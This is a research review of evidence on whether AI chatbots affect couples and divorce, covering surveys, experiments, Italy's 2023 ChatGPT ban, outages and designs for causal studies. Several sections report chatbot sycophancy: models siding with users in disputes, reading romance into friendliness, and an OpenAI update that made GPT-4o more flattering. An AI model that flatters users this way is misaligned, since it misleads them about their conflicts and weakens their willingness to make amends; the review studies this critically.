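Most chatbot use has nothing to do with relationships. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 6 per cent of these, users wanted guidance on what to do in their own lives, and 12 per cent of those conversations concerned relationships. That is roughly 0.7 per cent of the total. Some of these users were asking about a crush, so the share about existing couples is smaller.

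*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's study of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic's category is narrower and its figure is a share of conversations, not messages, so the two figures don't show that ChatGPT users ask about relationships more often.

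A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people. At Anthropic's rate, someone who has 300 conversations a year would have roughly two about a relationship. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. That survey, *Singles in America*, covers single people, so it is a poor guide to married couples. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI models, a category that includes much more than romance.

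Hours of chatbot use are a weak measure of exposure, because one conversation on the night of a bad quarrel could matter more to a marriage than a year of asking for help with recipes and spreadsheets.

### Advice based on one side of a quarrel

A chatbot usually has only one partner's account to work from. Using an automatic classifier, Anthropic's researchers found sycophancy in 25 per cent of relationship conversations, compared with 9 per cent of all guidance conversations. Often Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, and in other cases it helped users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness. Users challenged Claude's replies in 21 per cent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent in other areas. Across all guidance conversations, the rate of sycophancy was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't.

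Cheng and colleagues tested whether such replies change what people intend to do. They first compared 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

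They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn live chat with a model that either affirmed them or did not. All participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour.

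Affirming replies reduced this willingness by 28 and 21 per cent in the imagined disputes and by 10 per cent in the real ones. The 10 per cent drop, about half a point on the scale, is the most relevant to couples. Half of the participants who received an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with three quarters of those who received a critical one. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change its effect on their judgement. Participants rated affirming replies as better, and in the live chats such replies made them 13 per cent more willing to consult the same model again.

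In the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments establish cause and effect but questioned some of the methods. According to passages quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argued that online commenters and experts may be a poor stand-in for the people someone would really ask, who are likely to flatter too. Cheng and colleagues replied, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), that they chose people with no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. Their results also held when they used paid online workers as the comparison. They agreed that nobody yet knows how the models compare with close friends.

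This objection matters a great deal for divorce, because a chatbot's effect depends on what the person would have done without it. A wife who asks ChatGPT about her husband might otherwise have phoned a sister who has never liked him, or gone to bed and felt better in the morning. The same reply could be harmful in one case and helpful in the other.

The experiments also compared approval with disapproval, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral reply, and add that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in a test with 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic model did not make participants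 blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than one with the neutral model. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, so both results may be right. But the second result makes it less likely that flattery alone turns people against their partners in a single conversation.

The models' behaviour is also changing quickly. Anthropic used the patterns it had found to create training examples for its next models, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as Opus 4.6. This figure comes from a deliberately difficult test, in which the new model continued real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were its own. The rate in ordinary use may have fallen by more or less than half. Another Claude model graded the replies, and Anthropic says it cannot tell how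 much of the improvement came from the new training examples.

A person who asked the same question a few months apart could therefore have received different advice. In early 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o that was instructed to affirm the user. Their results are much weaker evidence about current chatbots than about the effects of flattery.

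### Advice that helps a couple make up

Research on chatbots for couples is sparse. Jung and Park (2025), in *Design Framework for Conversational Agent in Couple relationships*, searched eight databases and found 1,295 records, of which only 12 were empirical studies that met their criteria. Two of those 12 tested the same chatbot.

In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (Jiang, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of 36 couples, a chatbot guided each couple through a conversation based on a well-known set of 36 increasingly personal questions. One version of the chatbot only asked the questions. A second also encouraged the partners to open up, for example by offering them choices and explaining why a question was worth discussing. A third did all of this and prompted each partner to respond supportively to the other. The second and third versions both led people to disclose more, but only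 the third reliably made them feel closer, evidently because of how their partners responded.

In *SpeakSoftly*, Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied an app for couples arguing by text message. The app holds back aggressive messages and suggests gentler wording. It can also help users work out what they and their partner feel and need. Eighteen couples tried three versions in simulated and real arguments. The most empathetic version worked best in the simulations, where it changed both how people wrote and how they thought about the conflict. In real arguments, a plainer version had advantages because it demanded less mental effort from people who were already upset. Results from simulated arguments may therefore be a poor guide to real ones.

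Unlike in ordinary chatbot use, both partners take part together in these systems. A husband who consults ChatGPT alone gets no reply from his wife, who may not know he asked. Chan and colleagues warn that even a shared chatbot can make things worse if partners treat it as a referee and compete for its verdict. Couples who volunteer for a study of their own communication are also probably keener than most to stay together. These trials show that a chatbot can improve a conversation under good conditions, but neither tested whether it keeps couples together.

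### AI companions as rivals

*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of people who have both a partner and an AI companion. It covers 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Fifteen per cent said they often chatted with an AI romantic companion, and a further 34 per cent had at least tried it. Seventeen per cent of married people were frequent users, compared with 13 per cent of those who were dating. Many used ChatGPT for this rather than a specialist app. Among frequent users, 30 per cent said their partner knew nothing about the chats.

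Willoughby and colleagues then compared the 9 per cent who often both chatted and role-played with a companion with everyone else. After controls for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance, the predicted chances of a high-quality relationship were:

| | Frequent users | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High stability | 28% | 42% |
| High-quality communication | 74% | 82% |
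| High satisfaction | 57% | 49% |

The survey's headline figure, a 46 per cent reduction in the likelihood of a stable relationship, is a reduction in the odds. The probability is 14 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of about a third. "Stability" is a score based on three survey questions, so it does not measure whether couples later parted.

The higher satisfaction, which is surprising if companions simply drive couples apart, came entirely from satisfaction with physical intimacy. Frequent users also reported more sex with their partners. People with a strong interest in sex may be more likely to try AI companions and also have more sex with their partners. Willoughby and colleagues suggest instead that companions offer a short-term escape from problems that couples ought to face. A survey at one point in time can't distinguish these explanations, or show whether the relationships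 were unstable before people started using companions.

The sample is another reason for caution, because it came from commercial online panels and 15 per cent of participants described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, well above the share in national surveys. A Gallup survey found that 10 per cent of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the previous month, which suggests that the 15 per cent figure for romantic chatbot use may be too high. The two institutes behind the survey exist partly to promote marriage. Their summary and main text also give different figures for some results, such as the share of users who wished their partner behaved more like the AI, which is 50 per cent in one and 60 per cent in the other.

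Ibrahim and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether AI can make other people seem worse by comparison. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits. During that time, people with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they spent no less time with others. They came to feel almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, which statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the drop in satisfaction.

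A fifth of a point is a small difference, and it may not apply to spouses. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a sycophantic conversation led participants to expect to need more effort to make someone close to them understand. The effect was stronger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional or custom-made characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or confided in them more spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. The associations with time in person were modest, between −0.14 and −0.17 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues measured both chatbot use and time in person at the second survey, so these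 associations may have arisen because lonely people turned to chatbots.

Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey. Among those who did and still used chatbots, fewer than 4 per cent described their chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner, while about 42 per cent described it as a supportive companion. The study is therefore better evidence about chatbots as company in general than about chatbots as romantic rivals.

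### Time and help no longer sought from other people

An assistant that never flirts or gives relationship advice could still affect a couple if one partner asks it questions they would otherwise have asked the other. Zhao and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI services. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 per cent of participants, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations participants shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

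Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. In-person interactions rose by 0.18 standard deviations and the sense of social support by 0.10. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Neither did working time, so there is no sign that AI had been reducing the time these people spent working.

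About 8 per cent of the comments from the 14-day group described asking other people for things they would normally have asked an AI for, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. But 42 per cent reported little or no change in their social lives.

Participants in the experiment knew they were giving up AI and reported their own loneliness, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. All of them had agreed to stop for $40 a week, so the sample excludes the people who depend on AI most. In the 14-day group, 86 per cent completed the final survey, against 74 per cent in the other group, probably because the longer abstention paid much more. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully correct for unknown differences between participants who dropped out and those who finished.

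It is also unclear how more contact with people would affect a marriage, because Zhao and colleagues counted contact with anyone. Extra conversations with a spouse might strengthen the relationship, while extra conversations with coworkers might do nothing for it or introduce a possible new partner.

### Legal help and the cost of leaving

Someone who wants a divorce has to find out what the law allows, what might happen to the house and children, and which forms to file. Chatbots make much of this easier to find out. One of the 12 studies in Jung and Park's review tested a chatbot for divorce negotiation that gave legal information and emotional support. No study appears to have measured whether such help changes how many people file for divorce.

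If it does, divorce could rise without any relationship getting worse. Suppose that in a population of a million married couples, 14,000 separate each year, and that a quarter of all separated couples get divorced in any year. The average wait is then four years, about the gap seen in Australia, and the number of separated couples settles at 56,000:

0.25 × 56,000 = 14,000 divorces a year

Now suppose that easier paperwork raises the share of separated couples who divorce each year from 25 to 35 per cent. Divorces rise by 40 per cent to 19,600 in the first year, then fall to 17,640 in the second and about 16,400 in the third, and eventually return to 14,000. No more couples have separated than before, but a researcher with only divorce records could easily conclude that more marriages had broken down.

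Information could also raise the number of separations if spouses learn that leaving is more affordable than they expected, or lower it if they learn that leaving is less affordable. Under the Coase argument, better knowledge of the law might mostly change what each spouse can ask for in return for staying.

Emotional support after a break-up could also make leaving less painful. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults to a survey alone or to a survey and one chatbot session of about 20 minutes. The chatbot asked users to identify a painful belief about the break-up, such as "I'm not good enough", and then question it. Among those who completed the survey a week later, distress had fallen from about 35 points by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the other. After a month, the chatbot group's advantage had shrunk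 to about 3 points.

About a third of the trial's participants dropped out before the one-week survey, and the comparison group had no conversation of any kind, so attention alone might explain some of the benefit. Inferring an effect on couples requires a further assumption, that people might leave more readily if they expected to recover quickly. But these participants had broken up an average of 18 months earlier, and nearly a third were already in a new relationship. The trial is more relevant to how soon people find another partner, which affects the share of people who are currently divorced.

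### Single people and the search for a partner

Single people use AI to write dating profiles and messages, which could lead to more meetings and more marriages. But AI may also make those messages less informative. Chan and colleagues describe a concern that people can't tell how much thought and feeling a sender put into an AI-assisted message. If couples learn less about each other before they commit, more of them may find out later that they are badly matched and break up. These break-ups would appear only years after AI became common in dating.

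AI companions might make people more selective about partners or less interested in looking for one. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Some said it had taught them to communicate better and given them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well. Participants also described losing interest in relationships with people and compared the AI to a drug they could not quit.

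A sample of sixteen people, recruited largely from online communities, can't show how common either reaction is. But if AI companions make people more selective, marriage and divorce rates could both fall, as they did with dating apps, even if existing couples don't benefit.

### From moods and intentions to break-ups

These experiments measured willingness to apologise, loneliness, closeness or satisfaction, mostly over a few minutes or weeks, and none measured whether couples broke up. Even if all 625 people in the ChatGPT experiment had been married, fewer than one divorce would be expected in a fortnight. The experiments also don't show how much a change in one of these measures alters the chance of a break-up.

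Most of the studies also leave out the other partner. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, the other person in the conflict never took part. If a wife feels less inclined to apologise after using a chatbot, her husband may apologise first, or he may also have asked a chatbot and feel just as certain that he is right. The trials with couples include both partners, but they are too small and too short to show whether couples break up.

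An invented calculation shows how much depends on the missing step. Suppose that 10 per cent of married couples include someone who consults a chatbot about a serious quarrel during the year, and that these couples account for half of all divorces. Suppose also that a quarter of them, at random, get one-sided advice, and that it raises their chance of divorcing that year by a tenth. The national divorce rate would then rise by

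0.5 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 1.25 per cent

That would raise the American refined rate from 14.2 to about 14.4. Now suppose that another tenth of the couples get advice that helps them make up and cuts their chance of divorcing by a quarter. This lowers the rate by 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.25, which is also 1.25 per cent, so the two effects cancel out and the national rate stays at 14.2.

Only one of these inputs, the quarter of couples who get one-sided advice, is based on data, and that figure comes from Claude alone. If a new model halved it and nothing else changed, the net effect would be a fall in divorce of about 0.6 per cent. A software update could therefore change whether chatbots raise or lower divorce, even if the number of people using them stayed the same.

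## Where comparable differences in AI use can be found

To measure how chatbots affect couples, researchers need to compare people whose use of AI differs for reasons unrelated to their relationships. Regulators, technical faults, product decisions and people's earlier habits have created differences in use. How useful each difference is depends partly on who had access, how long the difference lasted, whether people without access could get it another way, and whether the difference could plausibly have changed the number of break-ups.

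| Source of the difference | Who can be compared | How long it lasts | Ways round it | Could it change break-ups? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban, 2023 | Italians and other Europeans | Four weeks | Easy to find | Too short to show in divorces |
| Outages | Users during an outage and at other times | Minutes to a day or two | Waiting, or another chatbot | At most a single quarrel |
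| Late launches and blocked countries | Whole countries | Weeks to years | Other chatbots, hidden location | Yes, if it lasts years |
| Age and companion-app rules | Mostly people just under and over 18 | Permanent | False age, another app | Hardly, among married people |
| Changes in a model's behaviour | Heavy and light users | Days to permanent | Another model, or paying | Possibly, among attached users |
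| Regional differences in use | High-use and low-use regions | Years | None needed | Yes, but the regions differ in other ways |
| Earlier habits or jobs | People whose habits suit AI more or less | Years | None needed | Yes, but the difference in use is small |

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, which it cites in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*. OpenAI then cut off users in Italy. In a notice titled *ChatGPT*, the Garante gave the company until 30 April to meet its conditions. The service returned on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*). The ban is attractive to researchers because it arose from a privacy dispute unrelated to how Italians were using the chatbot.

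Two research teams used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study programmers. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records the time of their activity there. One of the teams, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 programmers in Italy with about 6,400 in Austria and France. They reported that output in Italy halved in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

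That figure comes from a single measure, for programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of releasing a new version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a usual level of about 2.4 per cent. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for programmers who listed no organisation.

The paper that replaced this one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), did not find the same fall. It used more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at the four working days before and after the ban began. It found no significant change in overall output, although Italians resolved fewer of the problems that people had reported in their projects. Less experienced programmers seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 8 per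 cent more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Only the increase in accepted changes was clearly significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, also studied the ban using GitHub but reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that output in Italy was 6.4 per cent lower during the ban. Among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, it fell by 15 per cent. The two teams used different periods, comparison countries and definitions of a beginner. One team also measured whether people produced anything, while the other measured how much they produced.

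Both teams also calculated their standard errors as if each programmer were an independent observation. But the ban affected only one country, so anything else that changed Italians' working habits that month would affect all the Italian programmers at once. A study of Italian couples would have the same weakness, however many couples it included.

### Building a comparison country

France or Spain alone may be a poor guide to what would have happened in Italy. Synthetic control is a method that combines several countries into a closer match. It gives each country a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one, so that the mixture follows Italy as closely as possible before the ban. The estimated effect is then

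effect in month *t* = Italy's outcome − (*w*₁ × country 1's outcome + *w*₂ × country 2's outcome + …)

The table gives an invented example, in new separations per 100,000 married people:

| | February | March | April (ban) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country A | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| Country B | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| Half A, half B | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Italy | 20 | 22 | 21 |

The average of the two countries matches Italy exactly in February and March, although neither country resembles Italy on its own. The average predicts 22 separations for Italy in April and Italy had 21, so the estimated effect of losing ChatGPT is one fewer separation. A real study would need far more than two months of data from before the ban, because the average of two countries can match a third for two months by coincidence. Researchers usually also repeat the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had imposed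 the ban. If several of them show gaps as large as Italy's, Italy's gap is probably due to chance.

Kreitmeir and Raschky used a more general version of this method to study attempts to get round the ban, rather than programmers' output. It estimates a few patterns that the other EU countries share, uses the weeks before the ban to estimate how strongly Italy follows each one, and predicts Italy's later figures from them. The outcomes were Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and the use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are.

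On the first working day of the ban, interest in VPNs was 52 points above the prediction, on a scale where 100 is the period's highest level. It averaged 21 points above the prediction over the week. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to recognise, rose by about 9 per cent, while use of its ordinary entry points hardly changed.

### How evasion dilutes an estimate

A comparison of all Italians with all French people treats everyone in Italy as having lost ChatGPT. In fact, some had never used it and others got round the ban. If these groups would otherwise have had similar outcomes, then

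estimated effect = share who used ChatGPT × share of users who really lost it × effect on those who lost it

Suppose that 15 per cent of married Italians used ChatGPT, that 60 per cent of those users lost access, and that losing access cut their chance of separating by a tenth. The national separation rate would fall by 0.15 × 0.6 × 10 per cent, or 0.9 per cent.

If someone has measured the first two shares, dividing the estimate by them gives the effect on people who lost access. It does not give the effect on people who evaded the ban, who probably relied on ChatGPT most. A person who talks to it every night about their marriage has more reason to install a VPN than someone who uses it for recipes.

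Bonabi and colleagues checked for dilution by looking only at the first week, assuming that few people had found a way round the ban by then. Output fell by 8.7 per cent that week, slightly more than over the whole four weeks. But VPN searches peaked on the first working day and then faded, which suggests that many people who wanted a way round the ban had found one within that week.

Using other chatbots could also dilute the effect of the ban, but the two teams disagree about which ones Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible during the ban. According to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard did not reach the EU until July 2023, and Claude did not launch in Europe until May 2024.

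### Why four weeks is too short for divorce

The ban could have changed divorces by only a tiny amount. Italy has about 80,000 divorces a year. Suppose that chatbots were raising that number by 5 per cent and that the ban removed the whole effect for four weeks, a thirteenth of a year. About 300 divorces would not have happened:

80,000 × 0.05 ÷ 13 ≈ 308

Chance alone moves a yearly count of 80,000 by about that much. The true number would be far smaller, since few Italians used ChatGPT in early 2023 and some who did got around the ban.

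Any drop in divorces caused by Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 would also be spread over several years of records, because Italian couples normally have to be legally separated for six months before they can divorce, or a year if they disagree about the terms. Some people would only have postponed their conversations with ChatGPT until May. And from 28 February 2023, a month before the ban, a reform let couples ask for separation and divorce in the same proceedings, which could have changed the divorce records much more than the ban did.

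A four-week ban is better suited to studying outcomes that react quickly, such as share prices, which can change within minutes because they depend on what investors expect. Savat (2023) reports in *A cautionary tale* that researchers in St. Louis and Singapore used the ban to study the stock-market values of Italian firms.

### Outages

Chatbot outages happen without warning and for reasons unrelated to users' marriages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* examines share trading during 21 complete ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, which controls for lasting differences between firms and for how trading normally varies over the day.

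The same comparison would work for anything couples do that leaves a minute-by-minute record, such as messaging each other, but not for break-ups. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* puts one outage at 34 hours, which is 0.4 per cent of a year. Most people can wait that long for an answer or ask another chatbot.

Some outages also affect users unequally. OpenAI (2023) recorded that on 27 February 2023 paying customers regained access to ChatGPT at 5.43 pm and free users at about 6.21 pm. In a report on another outage, OpenAI said it had temporarily restricted traffic from some regions to protect its main systems. These differences let researchers compare people with and without access at the same time, but only for minutes or hours. The second outage also involved heavy demand. If a news event sends millions of people to ChatGPT at once and causes an outage,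 the timing of that outage is not random with respect to what is happening in their lives.

Outages may be more useful for finding out who is attached to a chatbot. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on Reddit discussions of the December 2024 outage, describes emotional attachment as well as practical reliance. People who post about an outage aren't a representative sample of users, so the paper can't show how common this attachment is.

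### Late launches and blocked countries

Companies often launch a product in some countries before others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used such a delay at Change.org, where people in the United States, Britain and Canada could use the site's AI writing tool eleven weeks before people in Australia. With Australia as the comparison group, the study found that the tool changed how people wrote petitions but not how well the petitions did.

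Two features make this a good model for a study of couples. First, once people had the tool, they used it to write more than half of their petitions, so access made a large difference to use. Second, once Australians had it too, petitions in all the countries moved in parallel again. If the countries that got it earlier had been diverging from Australia for some other reason, they would probably have continued to diverge.

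A companion app that launched in one country several months before it launched in a similar one would offer the same comparison. Eleven weeks would be too short to show an effect on divorces but might be long enough to show one on separations, if a chatbot's advice can worsen a quarrel within weeks. The late launches of Bard and Claude in Europe are less useful because Europeans outside Italy already had ChatGPT, so a comparison with America would show the effect of having a second or third chatbot.

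Some countries have gone without ChatGPT for years, long enough for a difference in divorce rates to appear. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among those where it was unavailable when they wrote. But several of them have their own chatbots, and people in others hide their location to use foreign ones. Their divorce laws, economies and recent histories also differ greatly from those of countries with ChatGPT. Synthetic control can't help much if no mixture of other countries resembles Russia after 2022.

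### Age limits and rules for companion apps

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Adults can use AI companions as before, so the law changes little for married people. Companies may also find it easier to make the same changes everywhere than to run a separate version for California, and the law would then affect the states that California is compared with.

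Age limits create a sharper difference. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. Researchers could compare people just under 18 with people just over 18, who are alike in most other ways. But few people of that age are married, no official record covers teenage break-ups, and 17-year-olds can give a false age. Many people also leave school or home at 18, which ends many relationships regardless of chatbot use.

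### Sudden changes in how a model behaves

Some changes to a chatbot alter what it says without affecting whether people can use it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. The company began withdrawing the update for that reason three days later. It would have been a nearly ideal test of one-sided advice if it had lasted longer. Anthropic's figures suggest that a regular user has about two conversations about relationships a year. At that rate, only about one regular user in 40 would have asked about a relationship while the update was live.

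The retirement of GPT-4o created a longer-lasting difference in access. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after many people complained, and retired it from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. For about six months, only paying users could keep using it there. Comparing paying and free users is weak evidence on its own, because people who pay for ChatGPT differ from those who don't. Free users who missed GPT-4o could also get it back by subscribing, so those who cared most would have moved into the paying group.

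When a change reaches everyone at once, researchers can compare people who had used the old version a lot with people who had used it little. Kearney and Levine did something similar when they used MTV's earlier ratings to study *16 and Pregnant*. For couples, the regression would be

separationᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + β × (earlier useᵢ × afterₜ) + error

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ₜ are couple and month fixed effects, and "after" is 1 once the model has changed and 0 before. Because a couple can separate only once, a real study would follow those still together each month and model the separation hazard, making the same comparison. β is how much more the risk of separation changed among couples with heavy earlier use than among those with light use. It measures the effect of the new behaviour only if the risk would otherwise have changed equally in both groups. That is doubtful for AI companions if some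 people start using them because their relationship is already in decline.

Replika, a companion app, offers a comparison that partly avoids this problem. Its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play in February 2023 and restored it the following month, but only for people who had joined before 1 February. People who joined in late January could not have known that the date would matter, so they should resemble those who joined in early February.

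Even this comparison would be difficult, because new users had little time to grow attached to the old version, and few people would have both a partner and a recent account. Italy would need separate treatment because its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a block on the whole app in February 2023. Comparing Italians with other Europeans would measure the effect of losing the rest of the app, not of losing erotic role-play.

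### Regional differences in use

Differences between regions last much longer than a ban. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 33 per cent of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used generative AI in 2025. The share was lowest in Romania (18 per cent) and Italy (20 per cent), and highest in Denmark (48 per cent) and Estonia (47 per cent).

Even a gap this wide would produce only a small difference in divorce. If using AI raised a married person's chance of divorcing by 5 per cent, the divorce rate would be 2.4 per cent higher in Denmark than without AI, and 0.9 per cent higher in Romania. The difference is 1.5 per cent, or about 0.2 divorces per 1,000 married women at the American rate. The difference between two countries' divorce rates can easily grow by that much in a year for other reasons.

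American states are easier to compare than countries because they share a currency, a federal government and much of their culture. Anthropic's figures from September 2025 show that California's share of Claude use was about twice its share of the working-age population, and Washington, D.C.'s was nearly four times. These figures cover only one company's chatbot, and part of Washington's use may come from people who work there but live and divorce in Maryland or Virginia. By early 2026, Anthropic reported that use had become more even across states, so these differences may keep shrinking.

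High-use places differ from low-use places in education, age and income. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, 52 per cent of Americans with a postgraduate degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18 per cent of those with no education beyond high school. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2025) tracked browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households. By the end of 2024, 19.6 per cent of households headed by someone aged 18 to 24 had used ChatGPT on these computers, compared with 9.2 per cent of those headed by someone aged 65 or over. Households with incomes above $200,000 used it most. The poorest households used it more than some slightly richer ones, probably because many of them are student households.

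All these traits also affect divorce. Fixed effects for each state or country don't solve this if, for example, graduates' marriages are changing differently from everyone else's.

### Predicting use from earlier habits and jobs

Instead of comparing places by how much people use AI, researchers can compare people by how useful AI was likely to be to them before it existed. The household study takes this approach. Blank and colleagues had a language model list five main activities for each of about 100,000 websites and judge which of them ChatGPT could do or help with. They then looked at how each household had divided its browsing time between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT came out:

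exposureᵢ = Σⱼ φᵢⱼ × *H*ⱼ

φᵢⱼ is the share of household *i*'s browsing time spent on website *j*. *H*ⱼ is 1 if ChatGPT could help with at least four of the site's five activities, and 0 otherwise. A household that spent 10 per cent of its time on a homework site, 5 per cent on Wikipedia and the rest on videos and shopping would have an exposure of 0.15. Nothing the household did after ChatGPT's release can change this number.

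Economists call this kind of measure a shift-share design, because it combines shares from the past with a change, or shift, that comes from outside. Many studies apply it to regions and occupations:

exposure of region *r* in year *t* = Σₖ (earlier share of workers in occupation *k*) × (national AI use in occupation *k* in year *t*)

Suppose that 50 per cent of office workers nationally use AI and 15 per cent of manual workers do. A region with 60 per cent office workers and 40 per cent manual workers has a predicted use of 36 per cent. A region with 30 per cent office workers and 70 per cent manual workers has a predicted use of 25.5 per cent. These predictions don't use data on each region's actual AI use, which local marital troubles might affect.

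Past habits don't have to be random for the method to work, but they must be unrelated to how the outcome would have changed anyway. For similar households, the condition is

Cov(exposureᵢ, Δ*Y*ᵢ(0) | *X*ᵢ) = 0

Here Δ*Y*ᵢ(0) is the change in household *i*'s outcome that would have happened without ChatGPT, and *X*ᵢ stands for traits such as age and income. Using exposure as an instrument for ChatGPT use, as Blank and colleagues do, also requires the exclusion restriction to hold. A regional study can instead rely on the national shifts being unrelated to local marriage trends, but this requires many occupations with independent shifts, not just the two in the example.

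Simply comparing households that took up ChatGPT with similar ones that didn't can be misleading. When Blank and colleagues did this, they found that the users increased their visits even to websites that ChatGPT could replace. The two groups had already been diverging before ChatGPT came out. Blank and colleagues suggest that some people started using ChatGPT because of an event, such as losing a job, that also gave them more reason to go online. Losing a job can also damage a marriage, so a researcher who made the same comparison for divorce could mistake the effects of unemployment for those of ChatGPT.

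Exposure predicted which households used ChatGPT. By December 2024, 24.4 per cent of the most exposed fifth of households had tried it, compared with 10.5 per cent of the least exposed fifth. After controlling for income, age, household size and children, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure (15 percentage points of browsing time) raised the share of households that had tried it by 1.4 percentage points.

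This is enough to study browsing, which people do every day, but not divorce. Suppose that taking up ChatGPT raised a couple's yearly chance of divorce by a tenth, from 1.4 to 1.54 per cent. An extra standard deviation of exposure would then add

0.014 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.00002

That is two divorces a year per 100,000 couples. The measure also covers only home computers, although many people probably discuss their relationships with a chatbot on a phone.

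A measure designed for couples, such as the time people spent on relationship forums before ChatGPT came out, could better predict relevant chatbot use. But people who read such forums in 2022 were more likely to be unhappy, and so more likely to separate in 2024 with or without a chatbot. Time spent on homework sites has little to do with people's marriages, so it is less prone to this bias but also predicts relevant use less well.

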